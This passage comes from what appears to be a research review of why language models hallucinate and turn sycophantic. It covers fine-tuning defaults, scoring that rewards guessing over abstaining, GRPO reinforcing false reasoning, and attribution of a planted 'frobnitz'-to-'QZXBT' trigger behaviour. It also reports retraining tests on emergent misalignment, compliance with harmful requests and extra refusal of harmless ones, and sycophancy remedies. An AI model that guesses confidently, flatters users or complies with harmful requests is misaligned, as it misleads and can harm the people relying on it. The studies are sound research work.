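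### What a model does when it has no answer

Interference explains how a model loses a fact it knew, but not how it answers questions about facts it never learned. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that it falls back on the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. A model can't easily learn the right answer to each of these questions, but it can lower its loss by learning which answers are common among them. If 60% of the unfamiliar questions about birthplaces had the answer "London" and 40% "Paris", a model that couldn't tell the questions apart would minimize its loss by giving "London" a probability of 60% and "Paris" 40%.

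The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. In a trivia test, labelling the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know" made the model give that answer mostly to unfamiliar test questions. When the researchers put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random training questions instead, the model gave that answer regardless of familiarity.

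Reinforcement learning produced similar defaults. With a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining earned −3, and abstained when it earned 0. Reward models had defaults too, giving unfamiliar answers high scores if the unfamiliar examples in their own training had high scores. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model whose unfamiliar examples mostly had low scores. Using it instead of a standard one raised the share of true statements in plot summaries from 54% to 80%.

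### Which hallucinations does each account explain?

Kaplan and colleagues measured only facts the model knew before fine-tuning, so their results can't rule out imitation as a cause of other errors. Interference is the better explanation when a model that once placed Milan in Italy now places it in Greece. Kang and colleagues' account fits the invented Hong Kong bookstore, because the model had no fact about it to lose and described it as it would a real shop. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't cover questions on which the model has partial knowledge.

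The experiments with a wholly unfamiliar attribute may involve both. In Dang and colleagues' small model, accuracy on that attribute fell by about 52% of its original level after one epoch, and the drop was about the same after 20. But the model had learned only around half the new facts after three epochs, and interference should have grown as it learned more of them, as it did in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. The early drop more likely occurred because the model quickly learned to give a plausible birth year for anyone, since no example of that type rewarded it for recalling a particular person's.

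The account based on defaults also helps explain a result from more realistic data. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in a crowdsourced instruction dataset into individual claims and tested whether Qwen 3 4B could already recall each one. They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, with the same 302 refusals in each training set, and asked each version for biographies of 500 people.

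| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |

Accuracy improved only when the model already knew all the claims in the training answers, and much of the improvement came from refusing to write about obscure people. All three versions were trained on the same number of refusals, but in the fully known version, refusing was the only response the model learned to give when it lacked knowledge, so it could become the default. Interference alone would not make a model refuse. Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on only one model and one dataset, and answer length also varied, averaging 16.5 claims in the fully known set and 12.6 in the fully unknown one.

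## Does reinforcement learning teach models to guess and to repeat their own errors?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the automatic check typically gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This scoring favours guessing. It also reinforces false statements in the model's reasoning when the final answer is correct.

### Why any guess beats "I don't know"

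The pretraining bound explains why base models state falsehoods, but later training could still teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, the expected score of a guess equals its probability of being right. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

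Their remedy, familiar from some school exams, is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence above which answering should pay. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). If a model is 60% confident in an answer, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

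| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so these benchmarks can encourage guessing even if no model trains on them.

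*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini also got 76.8% wrong, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most questions. A penalty of 0.1 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower score had come from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

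The team also tested whether models adjust to a scoring rule stated in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. Because users rarely state a penalty, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies one without telling the systems it tests, to measure their default behavior. Its penalty of 4 means that answering is worthwhile only when a system is more than 80% confident.

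These results concern finished models. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, said in a talk that their argument is "entirely theoretical". It shows which behaviour a score favours, but experiments are needed to establish whether training produces that behaviour.

### Does reinforcement learning reduce abstention?

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but this reply earned zero reward, the same as a wrong answer. The researchers then tested the models on questions that have no answer. In one, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem said the set starts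 with 1, and without this detail the erased number could be almost anything. After standard training, a model assumed the set had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Refusals fell in all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. For instance, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's refusal rate on one set of maths questions fell from 30% to 8%. The researchers counted only the exact reply "I don't know" as a refusal, so they would not have counted a reply that explained what information was missing.

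They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares models trained without and with these problems.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, AMC 2023 maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
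| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model learned to refuse reliably only when at least 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Accuracy fell most on AMC 2023, but that test has only 40 problems. On the four other maths tests, accuracy fell by at most five points.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but the reward they used teaches models to notice missing information, which is different from admitting ignorance. The average reward for refusing is the probability that the problem is unanswerable, while the average reward for answering is the probability that the answer is right. If a problem has a solution but the model can't find it, a guess still has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". The results on factual questions seem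 to support the broader conclusion, but all the answerable test questions were maths problems, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have done just as well.

### How a correct answer can reinforce a false statement

Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage:

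advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

GRPO makes every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage depends only on the final answer, but it applies to the reasoning too.

Suppose a model writes four answers to the question "What is the highest mountain in Africa?"

| Sample | Statement in the reasoning | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
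|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kilimanjaro is in Kenya | Kilimanjaro | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Mount Kenya is 6,500 metres high | Mount Kenya | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania | Mount Kenya | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | I can't recall which is higher | I don't know | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The update reinforces the false statement that Kilimanjaro is in Kenya because it appears in the only sample with the right answer. It also discourages the true statement in sample 3 and discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer. If sample 1 had continued with "no, it's in Tanzania", the false sentence would still have received an advantage of +1.73. If all four samples had earned 0, every advantage would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the question. GRPO therefore discourages abstaining only on questions where another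 attempt succeeds.

### Do models memorise their own false statements?

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested this in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* on six open models: four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, Olmo 3 7B Think, and OLMoE 1B-7B. They used trivia questions from TriviaQA, and questions from QuALITY about stories and articles used beforehand to further pretrain the models. For each dataset, they trained every model on 3,609 questions with GRPO, sampling eight answers per question, and held out another 1,000 questions.

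From answers that were correct in the end, GPT-4.1-mini extracted a false statement in the reasoning, after checking it against the story or the web. It then turned the statement into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one of four options. The researchers put this question to checkpoints from before and after the model had trained on the answer. Their memorization score for a false statement h is

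m(h) = [a(Mₛ₊₁, h) + … + a(M_T, h)] / (T − s) − a(Mₛ, h)

Here Mₛ is the last checkpoint before the update, M_T is the final one, and a is 1 if the checkpoint picks the falsehood and 0 if it doesn't. If a model rejects the falsehood before the update but picks it at three of the four later checkpoints, the score is 0.75. Averaging over later checkpoints gives less weight to a change that soon fades.

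The average score was 4.83 percentage points for false statements in rewarded answers, compared with 0.17 for false statements the models had made about the 1,000 questions left out of training. Every model showed a clear rise on both datasets, ranging from 3.19 to 6.88 points. A second version of the test replaced one of the options with "None of the above" so the model could reject the falsehood.

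| Where the false statement came from | Change in choosing it | Change in choosing "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|
| Training answers that were correct in the end | +4.83 points | −7.23 points |
| Training answers that were wrong in the end | −1.08 points | +7.94 points |
| Questions left out of training | +0.17 points | −0.07 points |

The second row, averaged here from the published results for each model, is the best evidence that the reward is responsible. Its false statements came from the same training runs but accompanied wrong final answers, and the models became less likely to choose these statements. Neither training in general nor growing confidence would produce opposite changes in the two groups.

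Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to its score. On TriviaQA, falsehoods that the model later took back in its reasoning scored about 3.8 points, and the rest scored 3.9. The largest gap in any model was 0.18 points. Reasoning models often propose an idea, test it and drop it, which is useful in mathematics. On factual questions, this habit gives the model more false sentences to learn from. In a sample of correct answers, between 27% and 55% of the sentences contained a false statement.

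Memorization was generally strongest for hard questions, possibly because GRPO gives rare correct answers a larger advantage. A correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one among eight samples, but only 0.38 if seven are correct. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that training therefore reinforces a false statement more strongly when it appears in a rare correct answer. The memorization effect was about as large with another algorithm, PPO, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced it by only 0.52 points. The models also did not forget these falsehoods during a second pass through the questions. Over the two passes, their accuracy on new questions rose by an average of 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown only an improvement.

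### What the multiple-choice test leaves open

A model that picks a falsehood from four options may never state it to a user. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this and treat the test as a measure of change, not of how often a model hallucinates. They also measured the probability of each false statement given the original question. After the update, that probability rose sharply for statements in rewarded answers, with no comparable rise for statements from held-out questions. This measure is closer to ordinary use, but it still doesn't count falsehoods in freely written answers.

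The models had written the falsehoods themselves, so they also favoured many of them before the update. On QuALITY, they chose the false option 61% to 80% of the time just beforehand. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to have strengthened errors the models were already inclined to make.

"None of the above" is an imperfect stand-in for "I don't know", because it means that the other options are wrong. In 39 of 200 TriviaQA questions that the researchers checked, one of the original options was true. The models chose the true option in 27 of these at first but in only 15 after one pass through the training data, while their choices of the false one rose from 8 to 14. Shuffling the options or writing new ones barely changed the scores, so the format of the questions probably doesn't explain the result.

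### Why attribution is harder when the model writes its own data

Atmakuru and Goyal knew which answers to examine because they had chosen a kind of statement in advance. It is much harder to start from an unwanted behaviour and search for the answers that caused it. In SFT, a researcher can delete an example and train again on the rest. In reinforcement learning, the prompts may be fixed, but the answers depend on the model at each step. If we delete an answer from step 50, the model at step 51 is slightly different and may write different answers, so the two training runs no longer share data.

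An answer's effect also depends on the others in its group. Without sample 1 in the Kilimanjaro example, the remaining rewards would all be 0, so there would be no update and nothing would push the model away from "I don't know". Researchers can examine the answers only if someone saved them. Anyone trying to find out which answers made OLMo 3 match users' opinions more often during its RLVR stage would face these obstacles.

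Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (a rollout is one sampled answer), tested attribution in this setting with BehaviorTrace, an open set of experiments built around a planted behaviour. Nautiyal first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct on ten examples that linked the nonsense word "frobnitz" to another, "QZXBT", then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the answers received a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. At the end of three runs that differed only in their random seeds, the model responded to "frobnitz" with QZXBT in 100%, 40% and 70% of tests.

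The answers that received the bonus are the known cause of the behaviour. In an earlier, similar set-up, retraining without such answers reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of random answers had no effect. An attribution method should therefore rank the answers that received the bonus near the top.

Gradient methods did much better than chance, but only about as well as ranking training steps by the size of their gradient, which uses no information about the behaviour. Under the best gradient method in each run, 39.2% to 42.1% of the top-ranked answers were boosted, compared with about 9% by chance. Ranking by gradient size gave 38.5% to 42.2% and did better in two of the three runs. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, and the bonus made rewards unequal, so steps with boosted answers tended to have larger gradients.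 The gradient methods found the steps in which the model learned something, but they did not identify the answers that taught it to say QZXBT. They could hardly have done so, because this test gave all the answers in a step the same gradient.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each answer and checked whether the methods ranked answers containing QZXBT above others from the same group. By the checkpoint used, 82% to 93% of answers contained the word, so the model gave answers without it a low probability. Ranking answers by their average token probability alone did at least as well as any gradient method. The table shows the results after adjusting for this, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

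| Training run | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Direction failed in the first run, although it should carry the information about the behaviour, and size failed in the second. When Nautiyal sampled new answers from the same checkpoint of the second run, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from guessing. A researcher with only one run and one set of answers could have reported either success or failure.

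The experiment covers one small model, one algorithm and one planted word. The logs didn't include the text of the original answers, so Nautiyal scored newly generated ones. He also tested only one type of gradient comparison at this level. The planted word should also have been easy to trace, since a text search would find nearly every responsible answer.

Scoring individual tokens was more promising. When Nautiyal built the target from places where the word QZXBT occurred in real answers, the gradient for its tokens alone pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.30. When the target put the word artificially at the start of a reply, the cosines were close to zero or negative. In the gradient for a whole answer, the other tokens probably obscure the few that matter. A false aside in a long chain of reasoning is similarly short, so scoring tokens might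 help to trace the errors that Atmakuru and Goyal found. Sycophancy can be spread across an entire response, so it is less clear which tokens to score for it, and Nautiyal leaves that question open.

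## Does removing the suspect examples remove the behaviour?

Researchers score a training example to predict how the model would behave without it, and they can test the prediction by changing the data and retraining. In such tests, removing examples has cut invented names in news summaries by 71% and compliance with harmful requests by 63%, but it has barely reduced the sycophancy that OLMo 3 acquires in preference training.

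### How a retraining test works

Researchers remove the highest-scoring training examples and train again from the same checkpoint with the same settings. With preference pairs, they can swap the chosen and rejected responses instead of removing the pair. For comparison, they also train a model with the same number of examples removed at random. They then measure the behaviour on new prompts and check the model's general abilities, since the behaviour may have weakened only because the model learned less overall.

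In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually thorough version of this test. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then used different methods to choose a fifth of the examples to remove. For each method, they trained 12 models, combining four random starting points with three orderings of the data.

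| Examples removed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The last row is a useful second check because a good ranking should work in both directions. The repeated runs also matter because a single pair of models might not reliably show a five-point difference.

Comparing with random removal doesn't rule out the possibility that filtering may reduce a behaviour by weakening training overall. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, filtered OLMo 3's preference data and compared the result with training at a lower learning rate. Filtering reduced sycophancy only to the extent that the model also learned less from the preference data, and lowering the learning rate had much the same effect. A filtered model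 therefore also needs comparing with one that had weaker training. Paulo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained only on the least influential fifth of their data. The model gave fewer harmful answers in general, but it had also learned the bad career advice less well.

### Invented people in news summaries

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) reported an early success in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned BART, a small language model by today's standards, to summarise New York Times articles. About 18% of its summaries named a person who did not appear in the article, and many of the reference summaries in the training data had the same fault.

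To find those references, the researchers took 20 summaries with invented names and corrected them by hand. They trained one copy of the model for a few steps on the corrected summaries and another copy on the faulty ones. The score for a training example was

loss in the corrected copy − loss in the faulty copy

An example with an invented name becomes harder to predict once the model has learned to avoid such names. Its score is the increase in loss from the faulty copy to the corrected one, so an example whose loss rises from 2.1 to 2.6 scores 0.5. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and used it to decide which examples to remove.

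A faulty summary and its correction share almost all their words, so the contrast cancels out most of what they have in common. In a test with planted errors, dropping the contrast reduced the ranking's accuracy from 96.4% to 17.7%.

| Examples removed | Summaries with an invented person | Word overlap with references |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.05% | 44.54 |
| 20,000, by contrastive score | 11.90% | 43.82 |
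| 50,000, by contrastive score | 5.24% | 42.51 |
| 50,000, by gradient similarity | 17.86% | 41.16 |
| 23,000, by an automatic name check | 7.14% | 44.94 |

The gradient similarity row is a rough control. Removing 50,000 badly chosen examples made the summaries worse and left the invented names almost as common as before, so a smaller dataset can't explain the improvement.

The name check, in the last row, removed every training example whose reference summary named someone the article did not mention. It achieved most of the benefit without reducing word overlap. The comparison favours this check somewhat, because the researchers used the same software to measure the results. Still, developers may not need attribution to find a fault that they can state as a rule.

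Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test on restaurant descriptions written from structured data, where up to 40% of the training examples contained errors. Using only five corrected descriptions, they cut the error rate from 6.08% to 2.76%. Handwritten rules, which other researchers had developed after studying hundreds of examples, cut it to 1.43%.

They acknowledge that the method may not help when the training data is clean. Summarisation is also a special case, because the article in the prompt contains everything the model needs. The closest test of recalled facts is *DATE-LM*, where removing planted falsehoods made the model repeat them less often. The equivalent test on real pretraining text would remove particular documents to see whether particular hallucinations disappear. Ravichander and colleagues left this to future work. In fine-tuning, developers may even need to remove true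 examples, as Gekhman and colleagues found with facts that were new to the model.

### Harmful requests in OLMo 2

Goodfire ran the best-known retraining test on a real preference dataset. It studied OLMo 2 7B's compliance with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a request for a message spreading lies about a competitor in "no more than 50 words", rather than sycophancy. Goodfire ranked the 378,000 preference pairs with its activation method, altered the data in three ways, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

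| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% |
| Drop every pair involving four of the 20 source models | 84% |

The test used 120 requests from real conversations, separate from the 150 generated requests used for the ranking. Filtering did not noticeably affect mathematics or instruction following, but swapping slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both methods made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

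Swapping does more than filtering because it replaces examples that encourage compliance with examples that encourage refusal. It is a stronger remedy but weaker evidence about the cause, because a model trained on thousands of extra examples of refusal will probably refuse more often, whatever made it comply in the first place.

The source-model test shows that developers can reduce the behaviour by choosing sources, but it doesn't single out four models as the cause. Goodfire identified the four models whose chosen responses appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs, then dropped every pair containing a response from any of them. If all 20 models had contributed equally, this would discard about 37% of the dataset, compared with 8% in the filtering test. Each of the four rankings that the researchers tried also produced a different set of four models.

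The activation method beat both a judge model and the gradient method LESS when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both did better than it at the smallest number of removals. Activation scoring also cost less than a tenth as much as either, not counting the work of building the behaviour direction. That work involved generating 100 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from each of two checkpoints, with and without the formatting instruction, and scoring all 3.2 million responses with GPT-5-mini. LESS also relied on this search, because it used the same 150 prompts that survived it. The judge needed only a description of the behaviour.

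### Traits that researchers induced on purpose

Tests on sycophancy itself have mostly used datasets designed to give a model bad traits. One score they compare, the projection difference, comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which used it to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model a particular trait. Calculating the score requires only the model from before fine-tuning, so developers can use it to predict what a dataset will teach the model.

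Kowal and colleagues checked such forecasts by retraining. Their four datasets contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and maths solutions with errors, though half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each, and a judge model rated the results for malice and sycophancy.

Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait, and removing the lowest-scoring ones increased it. For malice in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. For sycophancy in Qwen, both Concept Influence and the projection difference beat standard influence functions on every dataset, and the projection difference was best on the opinions and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the projection difference did best there because it accounts for Qwen already being somewhat sycophantic. In Llama, even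 plain projection worked well for sycophancy, and standard influence functions again did worse.

These results show that the scores can pick out data that makes a model sycophantic, but the task was fairly easy. Half of each dataset was harmful, so random choices would be right half the time. Kowal and colleagues also report that training on the full insecure code dataset produced a malice score of about 1%, while training on only the most influential subset produced about 10%. Part of that increase may have come simply from leaving out the harmless half.

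They also tried filtering OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. About 2% to 3% of it is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on the whole dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that plain projection rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, but a malice score of 0.8. Malice rose with the amount of training data, so some of this benefit may have come from training on fewer examples.

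### Bad content and harmful effect

Instead of using attribution, one can have a classifier or another language model read the examples and remove the worst. Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. When all the training examples were bad advice, removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the model's behaviour. When half the advice was good, WildGuard distinguished good from bad almost perfectly, and much better than influence scores did, but filtering by influence scores still worked at least as well as filtering by WildGuard.

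The worst-looking examples are not always the ones that change a model most. To find out what makes an example influential, Paulo and colleagues had a judge rate examples for wrongness, potential for harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to be more influential, but the relationship was moderate, and selecting examples by these ratings had less effect than selecting them by influence.

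An example's influence also depends on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores still had some effect, but usually less than filtering with OLMo's own scores. A dataset cleaned for one model may therefore need cleaning again for another.

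### Inspecting preference data before training

Retraining tests usually begin with a fault someone has already noticed. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead tried to predict faults from the data. They examined Dolci, the preference dataset behind OLMo 3, and then used it to train Llama 3.1 8B.

Their method uses a sparse autoencoder to describe each response by the features it contains, such as refusal or a formatting style. It groups pairs whose responses cover similar topics, then measures how strongly the labels favour each feature within a group. A feature counts +1 if it appears only in the chosen response, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The method then calculates

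average inside the group − average outside it

Suppose that only the chosen response refuses in 10% of pairs about illegal activity, and only the rejected response refuses in 40%. The average is 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30. If the average for all other pairs is +0.05, the difference is −0.35, which predicts that the model will learn to refuse requests about illegal activity less often. Subtracting the average for other pairs corrects for features that are common in chosen responses everywhere, perhaps because those responses are longer.

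For patterns like these, the forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how the model's features changed during DPO (R² = 0.9). A second version, for patterns that depend on the kind of prompt, produced forecasts that accounted for 58%. Bhalla and colleagues measured both on prompts from Dolci itself, so the forecasts may be less accurate for ordinary users' questions.

The method showed that Dolci rewarded some compliance with unsafe requests, and standard safety tests confirmed that DPO had made the model less safe. The second version identified a group of physics questions on which the labels favoured sycophantic answers. After training, the model was more likely to adopt a user's speculative theory than to correct it. It also added more links to its answers on sensitive subjects, and almost all the links the researchers checked by hand were invented.

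These patterns were still hard to remove after they had been found. Bhalla and colleagues tried filtering and several methods that change the training process, and reported the one that worked best for each behaviour. These best methods reduced physics sycophancy and invented links on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant. They suspect that physics sycophancy is hard to separate from how the model answers users in general.

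### When should filtering work?

Filtering was not consistently more effective on faults that researchers planted than on those that arose in real training. It greatly reduced the invented names in news summaries and OLMo 2's harmful compliance, both of which arose from real datasets. Researchers deliberately planted the bad career advice, but removing the most influential fifth of it lowered harmful answers by only five percentage points.

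The result depends more on whether the behaviour comes from a distinct minority of examples. A summary that names someone missing from the article can be told apart from one that doesn't, and the preference pairs at the top of Goodfire's ranking plainly rewarded compliance over refusal. In the career dataset, however, every example was bad advice, and training on a random 5% made the model slightly worse than training on the full dataset did. After Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of the examples, the remaining 80% was still 16 times the amount needed to produce the behaviour.

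The source of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 is spread more widely across the training data. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 preference pairs with little effect. Fel and colleagues used a behaviour direction that was better at making the model sycophantic, and removing 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy by a small but statistically significant amount. A judge model labelled fewer than 1% of the responses sycophantic, and more of those were rejected than chosen. The words that most strongly activated the direction looked much like those that activated a random direction.

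A ranking can be correct even if removing the top-ranked examples doesn't remove the behaviour. Training on those examples alone can help test whether it is. In the experiments on bad advice, training on one selected 5% of the data led to harmful answers up to 60% of the time, while training on another selected 5% led to only 20%, so the ranking was informative even though removal achieved little. The same check on OLMo 3's Qwen3 pairs was inconclusive, because the top-ranked pairs made student models barely more sycophantic than random pairs did.

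Filtering also does less if the behaviour began at an earlier stage of training. Bhalla and colleagues used a keyword search to remove preference pairs that taught the model to write questionable fan fiction, but DPO on the remaining pairs still made the model write more of it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. The remaining preference pairs may have strengthened a habit the model already had.

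The same limit probably applies to much of sycophancy. In the checkpoint tests by Yang and colleagues, preference training added only four points to OLMo 3's social sycophancy score, so discarding the entire preference dataset would lower the score by at most four points. Retraining without the highest-scoring SFT datasets would be a more informative test than filtering the preference pairs further.

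Finally, a filter may remove more than its target. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold type, the model often also used fewer tables and emojis, because some of their classifiers had learned to detect elaborate formatting in general. A sycophancy filter could similarly reduce politeness or justified agreement. A retraining test should therefore include questions on which the user is right, to check that the model still agrees.

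## Do data fixes work better than training the behaviour directly?

Developers can reduce a behaviour without finding its source, by leaving the original data in place and training the model not to flatter users or invent facts. In several tests, this behavioural training cut sycophancy to a few percent of questions, or back to its original level. But the training may be easier to undo than a change to the data. In one experiment, a corrected model became sycophantic again after five training steps, while a model that had never trained on the data that caused the sycophancy took more than 50 steps to become sycophantic.

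### Where the two remedies overlap

A data-level fix changes the examples that cause the behaviour, as when Goodfire deleted preference pairs that taught OLMo 2 to comply with harmful requests. Behavioural training adds something that targets the behaviour, such as new examples, a new reward or an extra term in the loss. The agreement penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues is behavioural training because it changes the reward but not the human ratings.

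Many remedies combine a data fix with direct training of the behaviour. If developers add thousands of conversations in which the model politely disagrees, they change the training data but leave in the examples that taught it to agree. Inoculation prompting, described below, edits the original prompts and keeps the faulty answers. A useful test is whether the source of the behaviour is still in the training data. If it is, the remedy has to outweigh or redirect what the model learns from it. By this test, adding counterexamples is mainly behavioural training.

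### Synthetic counterexamples

Wei and colleagues tried this on Google's PaLM models in 2023. They used 17 public datasets to make true and false statements, for instance about whether "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. In each example, the user was an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with a statement, and the target answer depended only on whether the statement was true.

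A model can learn this rule only if it knows which statements are true. Otherwise the target answers look random, and it may learn to answer at random whenever a user states an opinion. The team therefore tested each model on 100,000 statements without the professor's opinion and dropped those it got wrong. They mixed the remaining examples with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one and trained for 1,000 steps. Training took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest, which had 540 billion parameters.

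After this training, the models repeated users' views on politics, philosophy and language research 4.7% to 10.0% less often, although none of the new examples covered those topics. The effect on arithmetic was much larger. The original models endorsed absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956,446, if the user did. After training, every model except the smallest rejected nearly all of these sums, and scores on general benchmarks did not fall. When the team skipped the filtering step, a model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically. The smallest model, with 8 billion, agreed with every false sum after training, with or without filtering, perhaps because it had only been guessing which statements were true.

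Every sum in the test was false, so a model that had learned to disagree with everything would also have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues left out true sums because the models could not reliably recognise them as true even when the prompt included no user opinion. On opinion questions, instruction tuning had made the 8-billion-parameter model repeat the user's view 26.0% more often, and the counterexamples reversed only about a third of that increase.

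### Five remedies on one test

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, compared counterexamples with four other methods on the same model, SmolLM3 3B. They used 800 true-or-false questions for training and 100 for testing. They asked each test question with and without a user's opinion and counted how often the model's answer changed.

One of the methods was pinpoint tuning, which comes from *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024). The method ranks a model's attention heads, the small units that move information between tokens, by their effect on sycophantic output, then trains only the top-ranked heads (32 in this case) and freezes everything else. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this approach in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They could detect sycophancy accurately using only a small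 subset of heads in a Gemma 3 model, mostly in the middle layers.

Another method, SMART, searches for good chains of reasoning and then trains the model on them by reinforcement learning. A third simply rewards correct answers. The fourth is Mytsyk and colleagues' own, and needs no correct answers at all. It uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the psychologist Dražen Prelec devised for surveys. The model answers a question 64 times, and each time it also predicts what percentage of people would say "true". Part of the reward is

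log(share of the 64 answers that match this one / predicted share)

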